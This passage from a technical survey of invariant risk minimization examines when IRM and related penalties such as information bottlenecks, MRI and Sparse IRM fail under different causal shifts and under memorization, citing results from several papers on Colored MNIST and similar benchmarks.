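A simulated version of the cow and camel problem is closer to the theorem's setting. The background features are a hundred times larger than the animal features and match the animal 95% to 99% of the time in the first three environments. With those three environments, the error rate was 42% for ERM, 45% for IRM, and zero for both bottleneck methods. With six environments, IB-ERM's error rate was only 2%, but IB-IRM's rose to 43%. The theorem doesn't explain this difference, but it concerns exact solutions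 to a constrained problem, while the experiments minimize a weighted sum of penalties that can interfere with each other. Ahuja and colleagues suggest better tuning to address a similar gap on the colored backgrounds.

On both colored-digit tasks, the penalty was much more effective when applied to the layer before the output than to the output itself, although the theorem is about the output.

### How common full information is

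Ahuja and colleagues claim that the invariant features are fully informative in "most human labelled datasets". They describe one exception, a picture in which the object is so blurred that the annotator has to use the background. They didn't measure how often this happens, and they classified the wildlife and colored-background datasets by assuming that annotators hadn't needed the background.

The claim is plausible for clear photographs of everyday objects. It is less convincing for wildlife cameras, where an annotator might use the location to identify a dark or half-hidden animal. It also doesn't cover labels that come from outside the input. If a laboratory test determines whether a patient has pneumonia, the shadow on the X-ray may only partly predict the label.

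A dataset's invariant features can also fully determine the label in principle but be only partially informative to a particular model. A network that misclassifies a few digits when it relies on shape can still lower its loss by using color, even when every label is correct.

### Later work on the remedy

In a later comparison of IRM variants, *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) reports results that favor the bottleneck. *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization* gives a related argument for restricting a predictor to a single feature. The invariance constraint would exclude features whose relation to the label changes, and the training loss would exclude stable but less accurate substitutes. This works only if the substitutes are less accurate, but in the example with multipliers the spurious feature predicts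 the label perfectly.

Deng and Jia (2022), in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, showed that compression can then favor the wrong feature. In one of their examples, the invariant feature takes six equally likely values, from −4 to −2 and from 2 to 4, and its sign determines the label. The spurious feature is ±1 in one training environment and ±0.5 in the other, and its sign always matches the label. The spurious feature has an entropy of 1 bit, compared with 2.58 bits for the invariant feature, so IB-IRM selects the spurious one. When its sign reverses in the test environment, every prediction is wrong.

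They also state a general theorem that ERM, IRM and both bottleneck methods fail if a linear rule on the spurious features separates the two labels across all the training environments and the spurious features have lower entropy than the invariant ones in each environment. The theorem is too broad as stated, because it compares the entropy of all the invariant features with that of all the spurious ones, while a predictor may need only one combination of invariant features. If that combination has lower entropy than any spurious alternative, the bottleneck can still succeed.

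The separability condition is plausible in high dimensions, where a linear rule can separate almost any small set of points. In one case that Deng and Jia analyze, the spurious features are probably separable when there are fewer than half as many environments as spurious dimensions.

Deng and Jia's method uses extra labels from a person. It learns a low-entropy feature and constructs two inputs that are identical except that this feature has opposite extreme values. The person then labels both inputs. If the labels agree, the feature is spurious, and the method removes it and starts again. Deng and Jia proved that this works for linear classification, even with one training environment. They also replaced the overlap assumption with the weaker assumption that any linear classifier optimal for the invariant features in training is also optimal for them in the new environments. The method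 needs someone who can label artificial inputs correctly, which may be difficult for images.

In a simulation where the spurious features had lower entropy than the invariant ones, the method made no errors with one training environment, while the other four methods had error rates between 40% and 50%. On Colored MNIST, it reached 60.0% accuracy, compared with 43.8% for IB-IRM and 20.4% for IRM. Ahuja and colleagues reported about 67% for both IB-IRM and IRM with the same color and label probabilities, so differences in training or tuning probably affect the comparison as much as the choice of method.

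## How the kind of shift decides whether the penalty works

An invariant feature has a stable relation to the label, but a relation can be stable in one sense and not in another. Suppose that in every country, 90% of cows and 10% of camels have short legs. If half of a country's pictures show cows and the rest show camels, 90% of the short-legged animals are cows. If only a tenth of the pictures show cows, that share falls to half. IRM compares this share across countries, so it would reject leg length. A penalty that compared leg length within each species would keep it.

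### What each kind of shift leaves unchanged

Each penalty assumes that a particular quantity stays fixed for the invariant features. This quantity is the average label given the features for IRM, the features given the label for iterative feature matching, and the loss for risk extrapolation. Whether the assumption holds depends on how the data arose, which a causal diagram can show with arrows from causes to effects.

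In the simplest causal diagram, an arrow runs from the invariant features to the label, and the environment changes only the distribution of the inputs. For example, one hospital may see more severe cases than another, but the same findings lead to the same diagnosis in both. The distribution of the label given the features therefore stays fixed, as IRM assumes. The loss can still vary between hospitals, because one may see more borderline cases, which are harder to predict.

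In one kind of shift, a hidden confounder affects both the label and the spurious features. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, give the example of predicting whether readers will judge a product review helpful. People who engage with book reviews may be more upbeat than people who engage with electronics reviews, and upbeat people may both write differently and judge more generously. Only the text features that mood doesn't affect are sure to keep the same distribution across environments. A penalty that equalizes the feature distribution across environments matches this case, but it doesn't guarantee good predictions, because readers' generosity still varies.

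*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* distinguishes two versions of this problem. If the strength of the confounder's effect on the label changes, no stable relation exists and IRM fails. If only the confounder's frequency changes, every causal mechanism stays the same, but the best prediction from the observed features may still change. A confounder is less troublesome if it affects the label only through the invariant features, because the label's distribution given those features then stays the same.

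In other problems the label causes the features. Diabetic retinopathy damages blood vessels in the eye, and a photograph shows the damage along with the effects of the clinic's lighting and the wear on its camera. The distribution of the vessels' appearance, given whether the patient has the disease, is the same at every clinic. If the disease is also equally common at every clinic, the vessels satisfy all three penalties as a feature. If its frequency varies, they satisfy only the penalty on features given the label.

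Label noise can also differ between environments. A change in noise variance, as in the 2019 regression example, is a problem for the variance penalty but not for IRM. Random flips of a class label are a problem for IRM too. Suppose labels are 1 for "cow" and −1 otherwise, and annotators flip 10% of them in one country and 25% in another. The average label of a clearly visible cow is then 0.8 in the first country and 0.5 in the second. IRM with squared or logistic loss would reject the animal's shape, although the best guess is "cow" in both countries.

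| What differs between environments | Label given invariant features | Invariant features given label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | Fixed | Varies | Varies |
| Confounder that affects the label directly | Varies | Varies | Varies |
| Label causes features, only the spurious link changes | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Label causes features, label frequency changes | Varies | Fixed | Varies |
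| Noise variance in regression | Average fixed | Varies | Varies |
| Rate of label flips | Varies | Varies | Varies |

"Varies" means that the quantity can change but doesn't have to. Wang and Veitch proved that three families of diagrams cover all the cases in which the spurious factors don't cause the label and the environments differ only in the distribution of a hidden common cause. Each family implies that one of three distributions is the same in every environment: the label given the features, the features given the label, or the features overall. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for data from several sources, similarly requires the features to be independent of the source within each label if the label causes the features, and independent overall if the features cause a label that a confounder also affects.

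A penalty that matches the kind of shift is necessary but not sufficient. In the earlier example with spurious means $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, the harmful feature $p \cdot z_s$ has the same distribution given the label in both environments. Penalizing differences in that distribution is correct for this model, but it would not rule out the harmful feature.

### Label frequency and reweighting

Wang and Veitch used two versions of the two-bit problem to show how much the causal direction matters. In both versions, shape matches the label 75% of the time. Color matches the label 80% to 95% of the time in four training environments but 10% of the time in the test.

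In one version, the label causes the shape, and 90%, 10%, 70% and 30% of labels are negative in the four environments. When the shape bit is 1, the label is 1 in 25% of cases in the environment with the most negative labels and in 96% in the one with the fewest, so shape violates the IRM constraint. IRMv1 learned a predictor that gives a positive output only when shape and color are both 1. Its outputs imply 42.5% accuracy on the test data, where the labels are balanced, compared with 75% for shape alone.

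The repair is to give each example the weight

$$\frac{P_0(Y)}{P^e(Y)},$$

where $P^e(Y)$ is the label's frequency in environment $e$ and $P_0$ is a reference distribution, such as equal frequencies. After this reweighting, a shape bit of 1 means a 75% chance of a positive label in every environment. Wang and Veitch call IRM with these weights g-IRM, and in their experiment it relied almost entirely on shape and reached the optimal accuracy.

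In the other version, the shape causes the label, and the environments differ in how often each shape occurs. The label frequencies vary here too, but the probability of each label given the shape does not, so IRMv1 succeeds without reweighting. Reweighting makes this probability vary across environments. The shape then agrees with the label 61% of the time in two environments and 72% in the other two, and g-IRM learns to output zero for every input.

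Researchers routinely balance the classes when training with IRM, and Wang and Veitch note that they often don't document it. Balancing assumes that the label causes the features. The original two-bit problem can't be used to test this assumption, because its labels are already balanced and either causal direction explains the data.

A predictor's loss can change with label frequency even when its representation is correct. If the distribution of features given the label stays fixed, the loss in a new environment is the training loss with each class's contribution multiplied by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one. When one of two classes grows from 50% to 75% of the data, the loss can rise by at most half.

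### Invariant predictors with different worst cases

IRM can also choose badly when it has found every invariance correctly. In the earlier example with three-valued inputs from Kamath and colleagues, $f_1 = 0.3X_1$ and $f_2 = 0.3X_2$ are both exactly invariant, but IRM picks $f_2$, which has the worse worst case, if the parameter $\theta_e$ is negative in training. The squared loss (halved, as before) of either predictor depends on how often its input is nonzero:

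$$\tfrac12\left(1 - \mathbb{E}[f(X)^2]\right) = \tfrac12\left(1 - 0.09\,P(\text{input} \ne 0)\right).$$

That probability is always 2/3 for $X_1$ but $2/3 - 2\theta_e$ for $X_2$, so $f_1$ has a loss of 0.47 everywhere and $f_2$ has a loss of $0.47 + 0.09\,\theta_e$.

Adding environments doesn't help if the average $\theta_e$ is still negative. Kamath and colleagues proved that for almost every choice of two or more training environments, the predictors that are invariant in training are exactly those that are invariant everywhere. The constraint therefore works as intended, and the error comes from using the average training loss to choose between the two predictors.

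Requiring the joint distribution of features and label to stay fixed would rule out $f_2$. Kamath and colleagues consider this too strict in general, because no representation can satisfy it when label frequencies differ.

The example also raises doubts about aiming for exact invariance. The sum $0.3(X_1 + X_2)$ has a loss of $0.44 + 0.09\,\theta_e$, lower than either invariant predictor's loss in every environment. The exact constraint excludes this sum because the average label given both inputs changes with $\theta_e$. But the sum's IRMv1 penalty is zero everywhere, so the relaxation allows a better predictor here than the exact constraint does.

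*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) gives a linear example of the same difficulty. Predicting from the label's direct causes gives a loss of 1 however large the shift is, while another invariant set of features gives 1/2. Keeping only the features common to every set that looked invariant in training would leave a single feature, and the resulting loss has no upper limit. *GRIT* (2025) explains part of the difficulty by splitting the bound on a predictor's loss into three terms, one for the training loss, one for changes in the stable features' distribution, and one for changes in the unstable features. Ignoring the unstable features removes only the last term.

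### Fixing the average output given the label

The reciprocal principle of Huh and Baidya, which they call MRI, reverses the comparison that IRM makes. It requires the average output given the label to be the same in every environment:

$$\mathbb{E}^e[f(X) \mid Y = y] = \mathbb{E}^{e'}[f(X) \mid Y = y].$$

The practical version, MRI-v1, requires only that $\mathbb{E}^e[f(X)\,Y]$ be equal across environments.

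Huh and Baidya argue that IRM is fragile because it sets a separate condition for each environment and never compares environments directly. Once IRMv1 weakens those conditions, nothing keeps the environments in agreement. Comparing the IRMv1 gradients between environments, instead of setting each to zero, doesn't fix this. In their regression example, that comparison still allows a non-invariant predictor with a lower training loss than the invariant one. MRI-v1 is weaker than exact MRI, but it still compares the same quantity across environments.

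The linear guarantee follows in a few steps. Let $f = w_c \cdot z_c + w_s \cdot z_s$, and suppose that $\mathbb{E}^e[z_c Y]$ is the same in every environment. Subtracting the MRI-v1 condition for one environment from that for another leaves

$$w_s \cdot \left(\mathbb{E}^e[z_s Y] - \mathbb{E}^{e'}[z_s Y]\right) = 0.$$

With more than $d_s$ environments in general position, these differences span the spurious space, so $w_s = 0$. The proof doesn't assume Gaussian features or binary labels. It needs about as many environments as Rosenfeld and colleagues' guarantee, but its equations are linear in the weights, whereas IRMv1's are quadratic under squared loss and can have extra solutions.

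Huh and Baidya tested MRI-v1 on images made of two overlaid wave patterns, in which the direction of the coarse wave was invariant and that of the fine wave was spurious. MRI-v1 was 85% to 86% accurate in the test environment, about the same as a model trained without the spurious correlation, while ERM was 50% accurate. IRMv1 was 52% accurate with the usual fixed penalty and 77% accurate with an optimizer that adjusts the penalty during training, so optimization accounts for part of the difference. On the original Colored MNIST, IRMv1 with that optimizer was 66% accurate and MRI-v1 was 65% accurate, but MRI-v1 had a lower test loss (0.64 compared with 0.69).

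None of these experiments changes the distribution of the labels or the invariant features, which MRI requires to stay fixed. The 2019 regression example shows what can happen otherwise. For $f = aX_1 + bX_2$,

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X)\,Y] = (a + 2b)\,\sigma^2,$$

which is equal at $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$ only if $a = -2b$. Every such predictor is uncorrelated with the label, so the best one always outputs zero. MRI-v1 therefore discards the invariant rule that IRMv1 finds.

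A change in label frequency alone is less harmful to exact MRI, which compares outputs separately for each label. MRI-v1 mixes the labels together. If the output is 1 for every cow and 0 for every camel, $\mathbb{E}[f(X)\,Y]$ is the share of cows, so MRI-v1 would reject a perfect predictor when that share varies.

### Choosing the constraint from the data's origin

Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, proved that no single independence constraint is valid for every kind of shift. They considered datasets that record spurious attributes, such as an object's color or the lighting. An attribute may be unrelated to the label, be an effect of it, share a hidden cause with it, or become associated with it through data selection.

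If the label affects both shape and color, the two are correlated. Requiring them to be independent overall would penalize the model for using shape, so the constraint should apply only within each label. Under confounding, the constraint should apply overall instead. Suppose good writing and an upbeat reader each make a "helpful" rating more likely. Among the reviews rated helpful, the badly written ones then tend to have had upbeat readers, so writing quality and mood are correlated within the label even if they are independent overall.

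The method of Kaur and colleagues, CACM, asks the user how each attribute relates to the label and applies the corresponding constraint. They tested it on photographs of toys in which the lighting depended on the kind of object. The toys also differed between environments, so the correct constraint compares features across lighting conditions within each category and environment:

| Where the penalty compares features across lighting | Test accuracy |
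|---|---|
| All images together | 72.7% |
| Within each environment | 76.2% |
| Within each category | 79.7% |
| Within each category and environment | 85.4% |

ERM reached 65.5% and IRM 66.7%. Even the least accurate constraint did better than both. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from knowing each image's lighting, which ERM doesn't use. The wrong constraints were also sensitive to the penalty weight, and accuracy fell below 40% when the weight was large. Kaur and colleagues tuned every method on data that resembled the test environment.

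Real datasets often combine several shifts. When Kaur and colleagues varied both color and rotation in handwritten digits, CACM's accuracy fell from 70.4% with color alone to 54.1%, and the best other method reached 49.3%. *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts* (2026) points out a related weakness of IRM-type penalties, which usually measure each environment's average loss even when the mix of cases inside an environment also matters.

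Independence tests on the data can sometimes show which constraint to use. They can distinguish an effect of the label from confounding and selection if the dataset records every attribute, all the attributes correlated with the label have the same kind of relation to it, and the causal features have the same distribution in every environment. Kaur and colleagues found that when the causal features also vary between environments, observed data isn't enough to make this distinction, and someone who knows how the data arose has to make it.

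Wang and Veitch recommend data augmentation as an alternative that doesn't depend on the causal direction. For the eye photographs, this could mean training on copies with different brightness and requiring the same representation for each copy. Augmentation removes the spurious factors completely only if the alterations cover all of their possible values and leave the invariant features untouched. The second condition could fail in a bird dataset, where changing the colors could change the species.

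### Using a shortcut without failing

How much a mismatched penalty matters also depends on whether ordinary training would produce a model that uses the spurious feature, and whether using it would do harm in a new environment. Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, treats these as separate conditions. The setting is again the two-bit problem, with a model trained by ERM using logistic loss and a small penalty on large weights. The invariant bit has correlation $\gamma = 1 - 2\alpha$ with the label, and the spurious bit has correlation $\rho_e = 1 - 2\beta_e$ with it in environment $e$.

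If the invariant bit is perfect ($\gamma = 1$) and the average training correlation $\bar\rho$ of the spurious bit is between 0 and 1, training gives the spurious bit a positive weight that is smaller than the invariant bit's. The classifier uses the shortcut but makes no errors in any environment.

If the invariant bit is noisy, the classifier follows the spurious bit alone once $\bar\rho > \gamma$. Its error rate in a new environment then exceeds that of the invariant rule by

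$$\frac{\gamma - \rho_{\text{test}}}{2}.$$

This is positive only if $\rho_{\text{test}} < \gamma$, and the classifier does worse than chance only if $\rho_{\text{test}} < 0$. In the original Colored MNIST settings, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\bar\rho = 0.7$, so ERM's predictions follow color. In the harmful settings of Kamath and colleagues, $\gamma = 0.8$ and $\bar\rho = 0.55$, which is why color never overrode shape under ERM.

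Li checked the result in simulations with $\gamma = 0.55$ and $\bar\rho = 0.80$, using 20 to 600 training examples and two different test environments. The formulas give the shortcut rule an error rate of 65% when $\rho_{\text{test}} = -0.30$ and 15% when $\rho_{\text{test}} = 0.70$, compared with 22.5% for the invariant rule in both. The simulated classifiers showed the same pattern. The model is deliberately simple, with two binary features whose errors are independent, so its thresholds may not carry over to real data. But it shows that an invariance penalty can reduce accuracy even when it works. In the environment with $\rho_{\text{test}} = 0.70$, replacing the shortcut rule with the invariant one would lower accuracy from 85% to 77.5%.

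## How memorization makes the penalty vanish

The failures described so far can occur even with unlimited training data. Limited data causes another, because a large network can memorize its training set, including the wrong labels. Once the network predicts every training label confidently, no change to the classifier would noticeably lower the loss in any environment. The IRMv1 penalty is then close to zero, whether the network relies on shape, color or anything else.

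### The penalty on a memorized example

Under squared loss, each example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to its error, so the penalty is zero if every prediction equals its label.

Under logistic loss, the size of the gradient depends on each example's *margin* $m$, which is the label times the model's output and is positive when the prediction is correct. Multiplying the output by $w$ gives the example a loss of $\log(1+e^{-wm})$, whose derivative at $w=1$ is

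$$-\frac{m}{1+e^{m}}.$$

The size of this term is about 0.27 at $m=1$, 0.033 at $m=5$ and 0.0005 at $m=10$. The penalty is the square of the average of these terms, so it is even smaller.

In the original Colored MNIST problem, color is wrong for 15% of the training images overall. A network that uses only color and has memorized nothing therefore outputs ±1.73 if its confidence is right on average. The gradient is −0.087 in the environment where color is more reliable, because the network is not confident enough there, and 0.087 in the other, where it is too confident. With $\lambda = 10{,}000$, the penalty term is about 150, which strongly discourages using color.

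Now suppose the network also memorizes the images whose color is misleading, and every margin reaches 10. The penalty term falls to 0.004. The network still uses color for new images, because the memorized corrections apply only to the training images. At a margin of 5, the penalty term would still be about 22, but the network could lower it by increasing all its margins, without learning to ignore color.

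*Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2022) proved that any model with zero training loss solves both the exact IRM problem and IRMv1, because no classifier can do better in any environment. It proved similar results for risk extrapolation and one other method. These results hold regardless of the number and diversity of the environments.

### Which memorizing model the penalty prefers

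Logistic loss never quite reaches zero, so models that fit all the data can still score differently on the objective. An appendix to *Malign Overfitting* assumes that a linear classifier can separate all the training data, and adds a small penalty $\lambda_2\|w\|^2$ on the weights to the IRMv1 objective. It shows that as $\lambda_2$ goes to zero, the direction of the best weights can converge only to a *maximum-margin classifier*, which keeps the closest training example as far as possible from the boundary.

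In the proof, the weights grow without limit as $\lambda_2$ shrinks, because larger weights bring both the loss and the IRMv1 penalty closer to zero. Both then depend mostly on the examples with the smallest margins, and they fall roughly exponentially as those margins grow. A direction with a larger minimum margin therefore eventually has a lower loss and a lower penalty. The result holds for any number of environments, any distribution of the data and any fixed $\lambda$.

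The maximum margin is a property of the pooled data, so the limiting classifier doesn't depend on which environment each example came from. The result describes the objective's best solutions, not the path of gradient descent, which is hard to analyze because the IRMv1 penalty isn't convex. But in the paper's simulations, IRMv1 without a weight penalty also came very close to the maximum-margin classifier, as did training with a penalty on the variance of the losses. Two methods that match feature distributions didn't maximize the margin, but they still separated the training data and failed in the worst environment.

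### Why noisy labels can favor the spurious feature

Label noise can make the maximum-margin classifier rely on a spurious feature, even though a large margin isn't harmful in itself. In Colored MNIST, a network that uses only shape has to memorize the 25% of training images with flipped labels, while one that uses only color has to memorize just 15% of the images.

In a simple linear model of this, each image has a shape bit, a color bit and a private feature that no other image has, which stands for the details that let a network recognize that image. The maximum-margin classifier has the smallest weights that give every training image a margin of at least 1. When there are many images, the private weights make up most of the sum of squared weights. An image with label $y = \pm 1$ that gets a score of $s$ from shape and color needs a private weight of size $1-ys$. Since $(1-ys)^2 = (y-s)^2$,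 minimizing the private weights amounts to fitting the shape and color weights to the labels by least squares.

For Colored MNIST these weights are 0.29 on shape and 0.60 on color. The classifier fits every training label, but on new images it follows color whenever shape and color disagree, so it is 10% accurate in the test environment. As $\lambda_2$ goes to zero, IRMv1 leads to the same classifier, by the result on margins. If none of the labels were flipped and color were as reliable as before, the weights would be 1 on shape and 0 on color.

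Bae, Choi and Lee (2021) report results consistent with this account in *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization*. They trained networks to classify the sentiment of sentences and added a punctuation mark that matched the label as often as color does in Colored MNIST, with the correlation likewise reversed at test time. With a quarter of the labels flipped, ERM was 30.7% accurate and IRMv1 62.0%, compared with 62.3% for ERM on sentences without the added marks. With no flipped labels, the corresponding accuracies were 56.2%, 67.4% and 76.7%. With noisy labels, therefore, the spurious mark harmed ERM more and IRMv1 helped more. The experiment doesn't isolate memorization, because flipping labels also makes the words of a sentence less predictive of its label.

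### When the penalty can act

The penalty is almost zero both for an untrained network whose outputs are near zero and for a network that has memorized its training data. Lin and colleagues trained a three-layer network on Colored MNIST with ERM and tracked the variance of the losses without penalizing it. The variance rose as the network learned to use color and then fell towards zero as it memorized the images. At that point, changing the color could still affect the prediction for 60% to 70% of test images. The variance vanished sooner in wider networks and with less training data.

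Applying a penalty during training only partly solved the problem. With IRMv1 and two similar methods, the penalty again fell to zero, but 20% to 40% of predictions still depended on color.

The timing of $\lambda$ matters for the same reason. A large $\lambda$ at the start can keep the outputs near zero, which is a reason to start low and raise it later. But if the increase comes after the network has memorized its data, the penalty and its gradient are already close to zero, so a larger $\lambda$ does little to move the network away from that solution. This follows from the formula and is not an experimental result.

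Early stopping ends training before memorization is complete, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, keeps the margins small. Lin and colleagues tried both with IRMv1 on 10,000 Colored MNIST images:

| Weight decay | Early stopping | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 95.2% | 21.8% |
| 0.001 | No | 86.4% | 35.6% |
| 0.001 | Yes | 84.2% | 41.9% |
| 0.01 | No | 65.3% | 49.8% |
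| 0.01 | Yes | 63.6% | 50.7% |
| 0.1 | No | 50.5% | 50.4% |

No rule based on shape and color can exceed 85% accuracy in training, so the network without weight decay must have memorized many images. Stronger regularization prevented this but didn't make the network learn shape reliably, and even the best test result was no better than guessing. At a weight decay of 0.1, the network learned almost nothing.

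### The effect of model size and data

Lin, Lian and Zhang (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization on Deep Models*, had already found that IRMv1 and risk extrapolation perform poorly in ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network. They used images that combine a photograph with a handwritten digit. The 2022 paper on Bayesian IRM varied the amount of data in Colored MNIST while keeping the width of the network at 390 units. It reported these test accuracies:

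| Training images | ERM | IRMv1 | Variance penalty | Bayesian IRM | ERM without the color correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 10.8% | 67.5% | 69.1% | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| 20,000 | 13.6% | 58.7% | 63.4% | 67.0% | 69.5% |
| 10,000 | 18.2% | 35.6% | 43.2% | 66.4% | 67.0% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 26.2% | 32.6% | 60.0% | 64.2% |

With 5,000 images, IRMv1 was only five points better than ERM. Widening the network had a similar effect. With 10,000 images, going from 64 to 1,024 units lowered accuracy with the variance penalty from 55.2% to 32.4%.

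Sampling noise may also explain part of the decline in the neural networks, so memorization probably isn't the only cause. In a linear regression test with two invariant and two spurious inputs, IRMv1's squared error rose from 2.15 with 5,000 examples to 13.75 with 500. A model with about four weights can't memorize 500 noisy examples, so this increase must come from sampling noise.

### Averaging over many classifiers

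Bayesian IRM replaces the single classifier on top of the representation with a probability distribution over classifiers. It estimates one distribution $q$ from the pooled data and another, $q_e$, from each environment. The penalty for environment $e$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim q_e}\!\left[\log p(D_e \mid w, \Phi)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\!\left[\log p(D_e \mid w, \Phi)\right],$$

where $D_e$ is the data from that environment. If the representation contains only invariant features, the distributions are almost the same and the penalty is near zero. If it contains color, classifiers fitted to one environment do better there than classifiers fitted to both. With little data the distributions stay wide, so the penalty depends less on how one particular classifier happens to fit the training images.

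Estimating a distribution for each environment at every step would be slow, so the method takes a single gradient step from $q$ to approximate $q_e$. It also uses the same random numbers to sample from both distributions, so most of the sampling noise cancels. Training takes about 1.5 times as long as with IRMv1 for the small network and 1.1 times as long for ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network.

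Bayesian IRM held up best as the data shrank, and the share of its predictions that depended on color fell along with its penalty. But only the classifier is Bayesian, so if the representation memorizes the training images and maps each one to a large number with the right sign, nearly every plausible classifier fits every environment and the penalty vanishes again. Lin and colleagues proved that invariant features give a penalty near zero when data is plentiful, but not that a near-zero penalty means the features are invariant. On the combined photographs and digits, ResNet-18 reached 59.3% with Bayesian IRM and 51.3% with IRMv1, compared with 83.7% for ERM trained on data without the spurious correlation.

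### Limiting the number of weights

Another approach is to make the model too small to memorize. *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2022) starts with a linear regression on invariant, spurious and purely random features. If there are more features than training examples, a model that uses all of them can fit the data exactly, so its loss and penalty are both zero. If the spurious and random features alone outnumber the examples, a model can fit the data exactly without using any invariant feature.

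Sparse IRM lets the model use at most $K$ features. In the linear problem, Zhou and colleagues set $K$ to the number of invariant features. They stated that the method then finds exactly those features with high probability if the number of examples exceeds a bound that grows with the logarithm of the total number of features. A few features can't fit many noisy labels, so the penalty still distinguishes between features.

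The theorem requires the user to know the number of invariant features and to search all allowed subsets. The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that the second-moment matrices have the same eigenvectors in both environments, which is generally false when only the noise in the spurious features changes. The conclusion may still hold with different constants, because the best weights can match in both environments only if they ignore the spurious features whose noise changed. A later paper, *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity*, claims to give the "first correct" analysis of this kind for Sparse IRM.

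For neural networks, the method applies the limit to individual weights. It learns a probability of keeping each weight while it trains the network, and it enforces the limit throughout. On Colored MNIST, Zhou and colleagues obtained these test accuracies at four widths:

| Method | Training images | 64 units | 160 units | 390 units | 640 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 50,000 | 59.8% | 68.5% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
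| IRMv1 | 20,000 | 55.6% | 62.4% | 47.3% | 36.8% |
| Sparse IRM | 50,000 | 63.5% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 73.6% |
| Sparse IRM | 20,000 | 64.7% | 65.9% | 67.9% | 68.5% |

Sparsity didn't help without the penalty. With 50,000 images and 640 units, sparse ERM reached 23.5% and ordinary ERM 22.6%. The timing of pruning also mattered. A method that prunes the network only after ordinary training fell to 53.6% with 20,000 images at the largest width. When Zhou and colleagues tried to predict an image's color from what the widest networks had learned, they succeeded 89% of the time with IRMv1 and 50% of the time, the rate for guessing, with Sparse IRM.

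The theorem probably doesn't explain these gains. The published algorithm has a target of keeping half the weights, which would leave about 330,000 in the widest network, or more than six for each of the 50,000 images. That is probably enough to memorize the data. Yet in a ten-class version of the task with 20% label noise, the widest network's training accuracy was 79.2% with Sparse IRM and 89.8% with IRMv1, which suggests that Sparse IRM memorized few of the wrong labels. Randomly removing weights during training may have helped limit memorization.

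The results for ResNet-18 are less consistent. On objects with colored backgrounds, Sparse IRM reached 87.4%, close to the 87.9% for ERM without the spurious correlation. Zhou and colleagues compared this with 78.1% for Bayesian IRM, but the earlier paper gives the same figure and reports 10% label noise, not the 5% that Zhou and colleagues report. On the combined photographs and digits, Sparse IRM reached 63.9%, about 20 points below ERM without the correlation.

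*RELand* (2023), a system for estimating landmine risk, avoids pruning by using a small network from the start. This is reasonable for a modest number of hand-made features, but a small network may not be able to learn the invariant features of complex images.

### Testing each update on another environment

Bae and colleagues noticed the same warning sign when they halved the Colored MNIST training set from 25,000 to 12,500 images per environment. IRMv1's accuracy in the reversed environment fell from 66.9% to 58.5%. The model trained on the smaller set was 72% to 73% accurate on new images that resembled the training data. The penalty was near zero for both training sets, so it did not show that the model trained on less data depended much more on color.

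Meta-IRM replaces the gradient penalty with a test across environments. It updates a copy of the network on one environment and measures the updated copy's loss on the other, then trains the original network to make these losses small and similar. An update that exploits the strength of the color correlation in one environment does worse in the other, which provides a training signal that IRMv1 can lose. Using the same environment for both the update and the measurement reduced accuracy in the reversed environment from 70.4% to 13.6%.

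With 12,500 images per environment, meta-IRM still reached 68.3%. But a network that memorizes both environments can also make all of meta-IRM's losses small, so Bae and colleagues added random noise to the updates and stopped training once the losses on held-out images were similar enough.

Meta-IRM also had trouble when the images had a second spurious feature besides color, a small patch in the corner. In the reversed environment, IRMv1 scored 13.4% and meta-IRM 54.5%. But meta-IRM's accuracy was also below 60% on data like the training data, so it had mostly stopped using color and the patch without learning to use shape well. The cause could be that two environments are too few for two spurious features, which a remedy for memorization can't fix.

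## Why no rule that fits all the training data can be reliably invariant

A model that fits every training example, including the mislabeled ones, can still predict well on new data from the same source. Researchers call this *benign overfitting*. They understand it best in linear models, but *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) cites several studies that found it in neural networks under suitable conditions.

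*Malign Overfitting*, by Wald, Yona, Shalit and Carmon, proves that in some linear problems no method can reliably find an invariant rule among the many that fit all the training data, although the same data is enough to learn an invariant rule that fits it less closely. Memorization can disable a particular invariance penalty, but in these problems even a better penalty could not reliably find an invariant rule that fits all the data.

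### Earlier results on the maximum margin

Two earlier papers studied one rule, the maximum-margin classifier. Gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches this classifier when a linear rule can separate the training data.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, measured worst-group error, which is a model's error on the combination of label and spurious attribute where it does worst. For Waterbirds, they trained logistic regression on random features from a fixed network and gave every combination of bird and background the same total weight in the loss. The worst-group error was 26.6% with 90 random features, but at least 42.4% in models with enough features to fit the whole training set. They also trained networks to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where hair color is correlated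 with gender. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while networks wide enough to fit all the training data exceeded 60%. The average error fell in both tasks as the models grew.

The theorem explains the pattern in the same way as the earlier linear model of Colored MNIST. The maximum-margin classifier keeps its weights small by using the feature that leaves fewer examples to memorize. Each input has an invariant feature, a spurious feature, and many noise features that make memorization possible. The invariant feature is a noisy copy of the label, and the spurious feature is a much cleaner copy of an attribute that usually matches the label. The attribute disagrees with the label in at most one training example in 2,001, while a rule based on the invariant feature gets 16% of all examples wrong if the noise in that feature has variance 1.

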